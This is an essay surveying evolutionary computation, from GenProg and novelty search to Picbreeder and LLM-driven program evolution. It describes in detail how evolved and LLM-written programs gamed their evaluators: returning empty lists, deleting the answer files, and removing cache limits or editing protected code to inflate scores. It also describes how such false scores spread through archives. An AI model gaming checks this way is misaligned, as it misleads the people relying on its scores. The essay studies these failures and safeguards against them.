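Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. A human programmer would be unlikely to submit such a repair, so the test writers had no reason to guard against it. But far more small edits can stop a program from producing output than can correct a particular fault. A rule that awarded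 a point for every number in its proper place would have given the empty list a score of zero.

In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran, so the scoring code had nothing to compare the output with and gave full marks to that program and the others in the population. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none.

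In each case the researchers eventually got working repairs by rewriting the fitness function or forbidding certain actions. The sorting program with the empty-list repair sorted no lists, while the faulty original had sorted some, so functional complexity fell as the score rose.

### What a collection of anecdotes can show

Most of these stories come from one collection by Lehman and colleagues, and the way they assembled it limits what it can prove. They sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of researchers who work on digital evolution, received 90 submissions, and chose 32, representing the work of more than 50 people. They made the contributors co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand. A second collection followed in 2026.

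The organisers accepted 32 of the 90 submitted stories, but this share is not the rate at which fitness functions go wrong. Calculating that rate would require the total number of experiments that researchers ran, including those in which nothing odd happened, and a call for surprises does not collect those. The organisers also picked what they call the "greatest hits". Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one, so published papers do not provide the total either. They conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. This is plausible, but confirming it would require something like the survey they suggest, which would measure how often researchers experience surprise.

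Not all 32 stories are about failures. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They wondered whether the robots would evolve a well-known design that steers gently left and right. Many instead evolved to spin in loops that drifted towards the light. Watson and Ficici examined the possible settings of the robots' connections and found that an extremely large share produced spinning, while only a tiny share produced the well-known design, which needed a delicate balance. Spinning also worked better at high speed, coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

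This is more direct evidence than the other anecdotes offer about why some solutions evolve before others. Random mutation is more likely to hit a large region of possible designs than a small one, whether or not the designs in it are what the experimenter wanted. The large region happened to contain good solutions in Watson and Ficici's experiment, and presumably contained tall bodies in Krcah's.

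### Harder terrain and more complex bodies

Every repair so far changed the score, the simulator or the tests to stop a particular trick. An experimenter who wants complex bodies might instead keep a simple score and make the world harder, so that simple bodies no longer succeed. Auerbach and Bongard (2014) tested this idea on a large scale in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*.

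Auerbach and Bongard's control environment was flat ground with high friction. The other 49 environments added rows of slippery ice blocks, combining seven block heights with seven gaps between blocks, each from 2.5 cm to 1.6 m. A body could get no grip on the ice and had to reach into the gaps to push itself along. They ran 100 trials in each icy environment and 4,900 on flat ground, or 9,800 in all.

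Sims's creatures were made of a few boxes, which limited how complex their shapes could be. Auerbach and Bongard used a genotype that worked as a mathematical function, taking the coordinates of a point in space and determining whether there was material there. Their program turned the result into a solid with a surface of small triangles and joined this to its mirror image with a pair of hinges. Only six numbers controlled how the hinges swung, so success depended mainly on shape.

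To measure a shape's complexity, they took each corner where triangles meet and subtracted the sum of the angles around it from 360°. The result is zero where the surface is flat and larger where it is pointed. They sorted these values into bins and calculated the entropy of their distribution across the bins, using the formula that Adami and colleagues had used for the symbols in a genome. A cube has three right angles at each corner, so all eight corners have the value 90° and the entropy is zero. If the corners of another body were spread evenly over eight bins, its entropy would be 3 bits. Bodies with high values look more intricate, and earlier work had found that the measure agrees well with human judgements. But the measure is structural, so irregular bumps raise it whether or not they help the body move.

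Auerbach and Bongard also had to choose their score carefully, because falling forward was a problem again. Rewarding the distance covered by the centre of mass would have favoured bodies that started high off the ground and toppled. Rewarding the distance covered by the rearmost point would have favoured bodies with a long projection at the back, which also gained by toppling. They settled on a formula that gave no reward for pivoting about one point, so the whole body had to move forward. They note that such tricks are most likely to evolve in difficult environments. Toppling scores about the same anywhere, while real locomotion scores less on hard terrain, so a harder environment can give toppling a relative advantage.

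When selection was for distance alone, bodies became more complex over time on both flat ground and ice, but the complexity that evolved was not consistently related to the terrain. To test whether selection had caused the rise, Auerbach and Bongard repeated the process with random selection. This produced more complex bodies than those in any selected population, much as random breeding had produced more complex brains in Polyworld. They argued that the comparison was unfair. Under selection, a good body can survive unchanged for many generations, while under random selection individuals are soon replaced, so their descendants accumulate more mutations. When they matched the number of reproductions, complexity rose much more slowly without selection, especially early on. They concluded that selection drove the trend, which depends on accepting the second control over the first.

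### Terrain combined with a cost

Auerbach and Bongard then repeated the experiment with a cost on complexity. They used NSGA-II to select for long distances, simple shapes and varied genotypes. For each trial they compared the final set of bodies that no other body beat on both distance and simplicity. A more complex body in this set must travel further than every simpler one. The shape measure is therefore a better indicator of function than it was before, because selection removes complexity that adds no distance.

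Under this rule, significantly more complex bodies evolved in many of the icy environments than on flat ground. The pattern was similar whether the researchers used the mean of the whole set, its median or the mean of its middle half. It was much weaker among the bodies that travelled furthest in each trial. The cost hardly affected these bodies, because selection preferred a simpler body to one of them only if it went just as far.

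In the hardest environments, however, tall blocks stood far apart, and bodies became trapped in the gaps whatever their shape. Because extra complexity did not help them travel farther, selection acted mostly on simplicity, and the bodies ended up significantly simpler than those on flat ground.

Changing the environment therefore led to more complex bodies only when complexity was penalized and the terrain was still passable. Albantakis and colleagues had found more integrated brains in harder tasks without any such penalty, but their animats had at most four internal units, and that limit may have had the same effect as a penalty by leaving no room for waste. Auerbach and Bongard also compared flat ground with uneven, icy ground in general and did not rank the 49 icy environments by complexity, so their results do not show that each increase in environmental complexity produces more complex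 bodies.

The answer also depends on the kind of complexity. In a related study, Auerbach and Bongard found that what they call mechanical complexity decreased in the same environments that favoured more complex shapes. *Criticality-Driven Evolution of Adaptable Morphologies of Voxel-Based Soft-Robots* quotes a later criticism that a complexity score gives little insight into recognisable features such as the number of limbs. Miras, Ferrante and Eiben (2020), in *Environmental influences on evolvable robots*, instead used a set of measures of their robots' bodies, controllers and behaviour to compare the effects of different environments.

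*Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* judged evolved bodies by their performance on eight new tasks, such as climbing an incline or pushing a box. Each body learned a controller for each task from scratch, so differences in performance could come only from the bodies. The paper reports that more complex environments produced bodies that made this learning easier. This result supports changing the environment when the goal is a capable body, even if the body's shape is no more intricate.

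## Searching for novelty instead of progress toward a goal

Auerbach and Bongard made the ground harder to cross but still rewarded distance, so a new kind of body could spread only if it already travelled well. But the ancestors of a good design may do worse than their rivals on the final task. An experimenter who suspects this can reward something other than progress, such as behaviour that no earlier individual has shown.

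### A maze with a deceptive score

Suppose a simulated robot starts ten metres south of its goal. A corridor leads straight north but ends at a wall two metres short of the goal, and the only route to the goal begins with a long detour to the east. The experimenter scores each robot as 20 minus its final distance from the goal in metres. A robot that never moves scores 10, and one that drives into the dead end scores 18. A robot that evolves to take the first part of the detour may finish almost 11 metres from the goal and score about 9. Selection removes it, even though it may need fewer mutations to reach the goal than the robots in the dead end.

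This fitness function is deceptive because the score falls along the path that leads to the intended result. The robot on the detour is a stepping stone, but it scores lowest of the three. The score accurately measures the distance to the goal in metres, but evolutionary progress depends on the distance in mutations.

Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied mazes of this kind in *Abandoning Objectives*. They use "deceptive" more loosely, for any problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve in a reasonable time. Deception in this sense cannot explain a failure because it is defined by the failure, but their mazes also fit the narrower definition. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* claims more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful guidance its fitness function gives.

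### Rewarding new behaviour

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008, ignores the distance to the goal. The experimenter chooses a way of describing behaviour, and a robot scores well if its behaviour is far from that of the robots most similar to it. In the mazes, the description was the robot's final position, and the difference between two robots was the squared distance between their positions. The program also keeps an archive of past individuals that were highly novel when they appeared. The novelty of a new individual *x* is its average difference from its *k* nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μ_*k*, in the population and the archive:

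ρ(*x*) = [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μ_*k*)] ÷ *k*.

In the maze above, the start is at (0, 0), the goal is at (0, 10), and *k* is 3. Three earlier robots finished in the dead end, at (0, 8), (1, 8) and (0, 7), and two others finished at (4, 2) and (0, 0). Now two new robots finish their runs.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | (1, 7), in the dead end | (6, 1), on the detour |
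| Distance to the goal | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| Fitness (20 − distance) | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| Squared distances to the three nearest robots | 1, 1, 2 | 5, 37, 72 |
| Novelty | 1.3 | 38 |

Selection for fitness favours A, while selection for novelty favours B. If the archive accepts anything with a novelty above 10, B enters it. A third robot that stops near B, at (6, 2), then has a novelty of 15 instead of the 35 it would have had without B in the archive. The reward for reaching an area shrinks as more robots reach it, so the population moves to other areas, and the archive discourages it from going back. The program compares robots with the goal only to determine when to stop.

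### Results in mazes and on two legs

Lehman and Stanley evolved the neural networks that steered the robots. They used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections. In two mazes, they compared novelty search with selection for closeness to the goal and with random selection. They ran each method 40 times in each maze, testing at most 250,000 robots per run.

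| | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium maze, average number of robots tested | 18,274 | 56,334 | not given |
| Medium maze, average connections in the solution | 24.6 | 66.7 | not given |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. (The paper gives three successes for closeness in one passage and four in another, but this doesn't change the conclusion.) The medium maze also had dead ends, yet rewarding closeness led to a solution in every run, compared with about half the runs under random selection, so a partly misleading score can still be useful.

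Lehman and Stanley then evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, against 2.9 metres when fitness was the squared distance travelled. The farthest any robot walked was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with fitness. More than 40% of the fitness runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps, a failure that resembles Sims's falling towers. The comparison was not perfectly even, because the novelty score used the robot's position at every second and the fitness score used only its final distance.

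Novelty search produced smaller networks in both tasks, which Lehman and Stanley interpret as evidence that it reaches a given ability with less structure. They still expect it to increase complexity over time, because simple behaviours are limited in number, and once a population has tried them, anything new has to be more complex. This is Gould's argument about the drunkard and the wall, except that here selection favours moving away from whatever is already common.

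Running time may explain part of the difference, because NEAT keeps adding structure as a run continues. In the medium maze, the runs that rewarded closeness took about three times as long, and their networks were 2.7 times as large. The walking task is better evidence for Lehman and Stanley's reading, because they followed both methods over the same number of evaluations. The best walkers averaged 88 connections with novelty search and 273 with fitness-based search. Connection counts still measure structure, though, and nobody tested how many of these connections the robots needed.

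### Novelty as a proxy

Lehman and Stanley call novelty a proxy for stepping stones. Like other proxies, it can reward the wrong thing. When they removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could drive off into empty space. A robot could then earn a high novelty score by leaving in a slightly different direction from its predecessors, without learning anything about walls. Neither novelty search nor rewarding closeness to the goal did well in this maze. Novelty search solved it in five of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness solved it in two.

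But a large behaviour space is not necessarily a problem. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per run, which described each behaviour with 400 numbers and allowed for a huge variety of meandering routes. Novelty search still solved the maze about as quickly as it did with fewer recorded positions. Lehman and Stanley suggest that small networks cannot produce chaotic routes, so NEAT finds orderly ones first. In the open maze, by contrast, even a very simple network can change its heading a little.

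The choice of description matters more than its size. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. This description treats a robot in the dead end and one halfway round the detour as identical if they are equally far from the goal. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid and treating robots in the same square as identical did much less harm. A four-by-four grid was the worst of the 24 they tried, and even then the search needed only about three times as many robots as usual.

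Despite its name, novelty search therefore still uses some knowledge of the objective. The experimenter who described robots by their final positions knew that the task was to reach a certain position. A search for new average speeds would also be a novelty search, but it would do little to favour robots that take a detour. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure must fit the task and capture the differences in behaviour that interest the experimenter.

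Novelty search also has no means of refining a solution. Once a robot can reach the goal, reaching it a little more precisely adds little novelty. Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 and found that novelty alone produced solutions fastest, but that combining it with fitness produced more precise ones. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to tune it. They also doubt that novelty search suits tasks such as classifying patterns, where no walls or laws of physics limit the possible behaviours.

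The search could continue long after a robot solved the maze, producing ever more elaborate networks that make robots stop in slightly different places. If stopping at a particular point counts as a function, functional complexity would keep rising. Lehman and Stanley admit that people would find this dull, and they conclude that functional complexity alone is not interesting.

### Competition among similar individuals

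One way to avoid useless novelty is to also reward performance relative to similar individuals. Lehman and Stanley tried this on virtual creatures in 2011, in a method they called novelty search with local competition. Each creature received one score for how unusual its body was and another for how many of the creatures with the most similar bodies it outran. A heavy creature that crawled faster than most other heavy creatures could thus survive even if every light creature was faster. A single run produced a wider variety of working bodies than runs in which each creature competed with the whole population. Sims had needed many separate runs to obtain such variety.

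MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune published in 2015, makes the comparison simpler. The experimenter chooses a few features and divides each into ranges, which creates a grid of cells. Each cell holds the best individual found so far with that combination of features. The program picks an occupied cell at random, copies its occupant with mutations, tests the copy, and finds the cell it belongs in. If that cell is empty, the copy stays, however poor its score. Otherwise, the better of the two stays. Mouret and Clune had made a similar chart in their work on connection costs.

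Antoine Cully, Clune, Mouret and Danesh Tarapore used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injury. They described each gait by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, with five levels per leg, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A new gait that travels at 0.1 metres per second and hardly uses the left front leg would lose to most others on speed alone, but MAP-Elites keeps it if its cell holds nothing faster. The finished map held about 13,000 gaits. When the researchers damaged the real robot, it tried promising gaits from different parts of the map and in less than two minutes found one that worked.

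In this case, the population was useful because of its variety, which selecting for speed alone would not have preserved. But the experimenters chose the features, and the grid has a fixed number of cells. Once good gaits fill those cells, the program can improve them but cannot record a kind of gait that the grid has no cell for.

### Minimal criteria and POET

Another remedy for useless novelty is a minimal criterion, a requirement that individuals must meet to have offspring but gain nothing by exceeding. Lehman and Stanley drew the idea from nature, where every lineage has to reproduce but can do so in very different ways. In the open maze, the criterion could be that a robot finishes inside the walls, so robots that drove off into empty space would have no offspring.

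In two maze experiments in 2010, novelty search with minimal criteria evolved solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or selection for fitness. As with the test rows for cellular automata, the criterion must be easy enough that at least some of the first individuals meet it.

POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, applies a minimal criterion to the problems as well. Its problems are obstacle courses for a two-legged walker in a flat, two-dimensional world. Each course has its own walker, and the program repeats these steps:

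1. It mutates courses whose walkers already do well, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump.
2. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and prefers those least like earlier courses.
3. It trains each walker on its own course, using distance covered as the main reward.
4. From time to time it tests walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a walker if another does better on its course.

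The last step lets a walker learn a skill on one course and use it on another. POET produced courses that its walkers could cross but that the same training method could not solve from scratch. For the hardest courses, training on a sequence of intermediate courses leading directly to the target also failed.

Step 3 is ordinary selection for a task score, so POET keeps objectives but changes them constantly. It does not assume that the best preparation for a difficult course looks like an easier version of that course. Impossible courses have no advantage in POET, unlike impossible test rows in the simplest coevolution of cellular automata. The courses became more elaborate, but every walker had a neural network of the same fixed size, so the original experiment could not increase the walkers' structural complexity.

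### Images bred by choice

People can also choose which novelties reproduce. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred images, and Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) presented it in *Picbreeder* as a case study in collaborative evolution. A visitor saw 15 images, selected one or more as parents, and received 15 new ones. Visitors could publish an image they liked, and others could continue breeding from it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, people rewarded "interestingness" on Picbreeder, and novelty search used novelty as a proxy for it.

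Each image's genotype was a small neural network that took a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned the point's brightness or colour. Auerbach and Bongard's genotypes described solid bodies in a similar way. Such networks can contain mathematical functions that produce regular patterns. For example, a neuron that computes a bell curve of the horizontal coordinate gives the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, so everything that depends only on that neuron is symmetrical. NEAT mutated the networks and gradually enlarged them.

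Most networks of this kind produce shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting images, including butterflies, cars, and a well-known skull. The skull's lineage was 74 generations long and included images that resembled a crescent, a doughnut, and a dish. Several visitors had picked its ancestors because they found them appealing, not because they wanted a skull. Visitors who came to the site looking for a particular image were often frustrated.

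### Re-evolving the images as targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same algorithm could find these images again if similarity to them was the fitness function. They chose six greyscale images of varying difficulty. Their program compared the brightness of each candidate image's pixels, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, with those of the target. They used Picbreeder's software but increased the population from 15 to 150, and ran it 20 times per image for up to 30,000 generations each.

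| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Generations: original | Generations: successful re-evolution | Connections: original | Connections: successful re-evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | none | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | none | 75 | none |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | none | 57 | none |

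Along the skull's original lineage, visitors saw at most about 1,100 images (74 × 15). Each failed run tested 4.5 million.

Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of image similarity would have made matters worse. The ancestors of the original eye looked nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations, so such a measure would have rejected them more firmly. To check that their own measure could work at all, they supplied the correct arrangement of neurons for the simplest pattern and let evolution adjust only the five connection weights. Evolution succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, so similarity was a good guide for tuning a design, though a poor one for finding it.

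The network sizes also support this. Woolley and Stanley argue that selection for similarity favours small local corrections, each of which adds a little structure, so the re-evolved networks become patchworks. This may be right, but these runs also lasted far longer than the originals, and NEAT adds structure over time. The failed runs are more informative. Among those whose final networks Woolley and Stanley show, the runs aimed at the warp ended with 17 to 26 connections, although 12 are enough to draw it. The runs aimed at the skull ended with only 22 to 29, against 57 in the original. The populations thus ended with more structure than the warp needed and probably too little for the skull, because the score rewarded resemblance regardless of structure.

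The comparison is less fair to objective-based search than it looks, because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after Picbreeder's visitors had found them. Visitors found a skull in 74 generations, but nobody had asked them for one, and Woolley and Stanley say a person who tried to breed it again from scratch would almost certainly fail. Picbreeder was therefore good at producing interesting images of some kind, which Woolley and Stanley think is a better test of an evolutionary algorithm, but it was no better at reaching a given image. Their experiment shows that similarity to a finished product can be a bad guide to its ancestors, but not that an experimenter who needs a particular product should do without a target.

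### Two networks that draw the same skull

Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, later succeeded where Woolley and Stanley's evolution had failed. It calculates how a small change in each connection weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights at once. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to train a network to draw the Picbreeder skull. Gradient descent failed on the irregular networks that NEAT had evolved, so they first rearranged the Picbreeder network into regular layers that performed the same computation. They then trained a second network with that layout, starting from random weights, and its image looked identical to the original. A different search method could therefore reach a fixed target when given a suitable network.

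They then compared the insides of the two networks. Each network's only input is a position in the picture, so any neuron's activity can be displayed as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patches, and the left and right halves of the image did not match until the final output, after 12 layers.

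Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull without any recognisable pattern. They say the Picbreeder network has a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the opposite a fractured entangled representation, and compare it to badly organised software with copies of the same procedure scattered across many files.

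The result is a particularly clear case of a score that cannot detect the intended trait. The sorting program that stored answers to twenty lists would fail on a twenty-first, but the two skull networks give the same output at every point of the picture, so no further test at those points could distinguish them. An experimenter who wants well-organised structure has to reward the structure itself, or something that depends on it, such as how well the network adapts to a new task. Picbreeder's visitors may have unintentionally rewarded something that depends on structure. A network whose mutations produced sensible variations gave them more attractive images to choose from, so its lineage was more likely to continue.

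One objection is that Kumar and colleagues looked at the wrong units. A feature in a neural network may correspond to a combination of neurons, in which case single neurons would look disorderly even if the network was well organised. They reply that this is unlikely because the patterns are so irregular. They also used a standard statistical method to look for such combinations and, in a separate test, changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised in both tests. These are judgements by eye about a few pictures. The paper shows selected examples of the weight changes, though Kumar and colleagues have published the full set.

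It is also unclear which feature of Picbreeder made the difference. The two skulls differ in whether the search had a target, whether people did the selecting, whether the network grew from a small one, and whether random mutation or gradient descent changed the weights. Symmetry appeared in the Picbreeder skull's ancestry long before anything like a face, so later features could build on it. People tend to like symmetry, so they may have selected for it directly. Kumar and colleagues cite Woolley and Stanley's large re-evolved networks as a hint that the lack of a target mattered more than NEAT. But that evidence comes from the three easiest images and concerns the networks' size, not their organisation.

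Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They acknowledge that such improvements could come from better internal organisation or from many separate procedures that together cover more cases, and that the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

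### Building on a representation, and training for one

If the Picbreeder networks are better organised, they should be easier to change without damage. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this on the skull, a butterfly and an apple. In the skull task, they trained each network on only one region of the picture, first until the mouth opened and then until it closed again, and repeated this 30 times. They then measured how much the rest of the picture had deteriorated. The Picbreeder networks deteriorated least in all four tasks of this kind, even though the researchers had searched for the best settings for the networks trained from scratch. When the target picture had an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, all the networks deteriorated badly.

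Lehman and Stanley made the first targets by varying a single weight in the Picbreeder networks, which gave those networks an advantage. They therefore had an image-editing model draw new targets, an open mouth and a smaller nose. The Picbreeder network again did better, though not every target they tried worked equally well. Lehman and Stanley also worked on the 2025 paper, so this result is not independent confirmation.

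They also added idle neurons to the Picbreeder networks, with connections so weak that the picture did not change. The more neurons they added, the more the picture deteriorated during later training. Unlike idle code in genetic programming, these neurons offered no protection, because gradient descent used them in ways that did not fit the existing organisation.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest evidence that abandoning the target may be unnecessary. They trained one network to do a task and a second to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity. They rewarded the first network both for doing its task and for having activity that was easy to reconstruct. Regular patterns compress well, so this reward favours regularity. A network trained this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more orderly neurons than one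 trained on the picture alone.

They also tried the method on division in modular arithmetic, where a network typically memorises its training examples early but learns to solve new ones only much later. The best version reached 99% accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth as many training steps as a network with weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small. The figure is a median over eight runs and excludes the work of training the second network.

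Compressibility is another proxy, and a network whose neurons all did nothing would compress perfectly. The task score prevents this, just as it kept Schossau and colleagues' animats from evolving complex brains with no ability. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that good internal organisation might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. Sheppard and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed objective can be enough if it includes a reward for regularity, but don't show what the more orderly networks can do beyond the tasks they were trained on.

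## Programs evolved by language models and scored by automatic tests

Sheppard and colleagues kept a fixed objective and added a reward for regularity. Systems that evolve programs with a language model usually keep a fixed objective too, and use an archive to preserve variety. FunSearch (2024) evolved single functions and found new constructions for the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extended the method to whole codebases in 2025 and improved matrix multiplication algorithms that had not been beaten in over 50 years. OpenEvolve is an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve.

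Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the loop that such systems run hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The system picks a parent program from the archive, favouring high scores.
2. It writes a prompt containing the parent's code, the problem and instructions for improving the code.
3. The language model replies with an edit.
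4. An evaluator runs the edited program and computes its score.
5. The program and its score go into the archive.

AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve also divide the archive into islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. Each OpenEvolve island is a MAP-Elites grid, sorted by code length and by how much the code differs from other code. A long program therefore can't replace a short one in its cell, which limits the damage from bloat.

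Unlike random mutation, a language model bases its edits on the existing code and the task description. But the archive keeps any program that scores well, so a faulty score can still misdirect the search, even if the model exploits the fault by accident.

### A missing cut in CacheCraft

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to save memory in language models. When a model reads a prompt, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache, which it rereads for each new token it writes. For long prompts, the cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. The group's system, CacheCraft, evolves rules that decide which tokens' data to discard.

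Each rule assigns every token an importance, and a short selection routine keeps the most important tokens. At 88% compression, the routine should keep 491 of a prompt's 4,096 tokens. The fitness function was the model's accuracy on RULER, a set of 13 tasks such as retrieving a fact planted in a long text. The goal was accuracy with a small cache, but the score did not include cache size. The evaluator relied on the selection routine to keep the cache small, and mutations could change that routine.

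Suppose five tokens have importances of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and the model has room for two. The routine reorders the token numbers so that the two most important come last, for example 3, 1, 5, 4, 2, and then keeps only the last two entries, 4 and 2. In two of four runs, a mutation deleted the second step, so the routine returned all five numbers. The evaluator never checked the length of the list, so the model kept every token.

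Both programs scored 95.6, suspiciously close to the 95.7 scored by a model with an uncompressed cache, so Poudel and colleagues checked which tokens the programs kept. When they restored the compression, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. The best existing method they tested scored 70.6, and the rule they eventually published scored 84.6.

If a program keeps every token, the importances no longer affect its score, so selection can't improve them. This might explain the 27.0, but the two runs in which the cut survived ended at only 28.9 and 20.6, so the rule may have been poor already.

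The corrected evaluator checks the list before it computes a score. The list must contain exactly as many tokens as the budget allows, with no repeats and no numbers outside the prompt. A program that breaks any of these conditions counts as invalid, however accurate the model is when using it. If the evaluator only lowered the program's score, the penalty might be smaller than the gain from keeping every token.

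The check is looser for rules that keep or discard tokens in blocks of 20, because whole blocks rarely add up to the exact budget. The list of kept tokens must be non-empty, free of repeats, within the prompt and the same length for all prompts processed together. A mutated rule that kept every block would pass. Poudel and colleagues separately propose a test for programs that keep everything, which would close this gap.

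### A mutation in protected code

The second failure occurred in a longer run of 1,500 iterations. This time the selection routine lay outside the part of the file marked as editable. The researchers had assumed that OpenEvolve would enforce the markers, but its default prompt did not mention them, and the code that applied the model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file.

At iteration 1,073, the best program relied on the same three measurements of attention as the published rule and scored 90.7 at 83% compression, about half a point below that rule. By iteration 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 had replaced it, because a mutation in the supposedly protected routine had again removed the cut. Poudel and colleagues reasonably report the earlier program as the run's result, but they could identify it only because they had worked out why the later score was false.

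Apart from this run, evolution mostly made small adjustments. The published rule started from a hand-chosen version that scored about 91.2, and 25 iterations of evolution added about 0.2 by changing its three weights. An earlier run started from a different set of five measurements, which evolution reduced to three without ever using the better ones the interface offered. The larger improvements came when the researchers changed the programs' starting measurements and how strongly the cache was compressed. Poudel and colleagues conclude that evolution with their language model refined existing designs but did not discover very different ones, though they allow that a stronger model might.

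### How an inflated score spreads

A false score does more harm in an archive than in a single test, because the archive supplies the parents of new programs. Ishibashi and colleagues used five islands of at most five programs each. The system drew a parent from the top 20% of an island with probability 0.7, and otherwise from the rest. In a full island the top 20% is one program, so the highest-scoring program was the parent of about 70% of the offspring. Offspring that inherit a false score then take over the other places. After every 50 new programs, each island sent copies of its highest-scoring programs to its neighbours. If at least one program moves each time, a false score can reach all five islands within 200 new programs.

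The size of a scoring error hardly affects selection under such a rule. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, and the best known total is about 2.636. In some runs, programs scored more than 10 billion. A false score of 2.7 would have dominated the choice of parents just as much and been harder to notice.

A team at IBM Research measured how far one exploit spread. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, had programs schedule 300 database transactions, in three sets of 100, and scored them by

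score = 1,000,000 ÷ (1 + total time).

The best complete schedule took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. Another program's schedule took 46 units and scored 21,277 because it included one transaction from each set and omitted the other 297. The evaluator checked for duplicates and invalid entries but not for missing transactions, so incomplete schedules could pass. GenProg's empty list had similarly passed its sorting test.

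*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, a second paper by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), re-examined these runs. The final best program used the exploit in only three of 120 runs, but in the worst of those three, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all programs had the same false score.

The team also reran programs written for Cloudcast, a task that involves planning cheap data transfers between cloud servers. The simulator calculated the cost from prices that the program submitted. A program that understated the prices got the same false score every time, so rerunning it did not reveal the fault. The researchers found it only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

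### A second program as inspector

Ishibashi and colleagues tried a more general safeguard in Vesper, their evolutionary system. Vesper's programs are written by coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run code and correct their errors before submitting a program. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that this agent flags cannot become parents.

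The group tested two language models on the circle problem, with and without the inspector, and with and without a database of earlier attempts. Each version had a budget of 40 million tokens and ran twice. The group afterwards discarded scores above 3 from the versions without the inspector.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs flagged | Best valid score with inspector | Best valid score without |
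|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how many honest programs the inspector flagged or how many exploits it missed, so these percentages are not detection rates. They conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. In the uninspected runs, scores above 10 billion appeared only with the larger model, which is consistent with this conclusion, but two models are a small sample.

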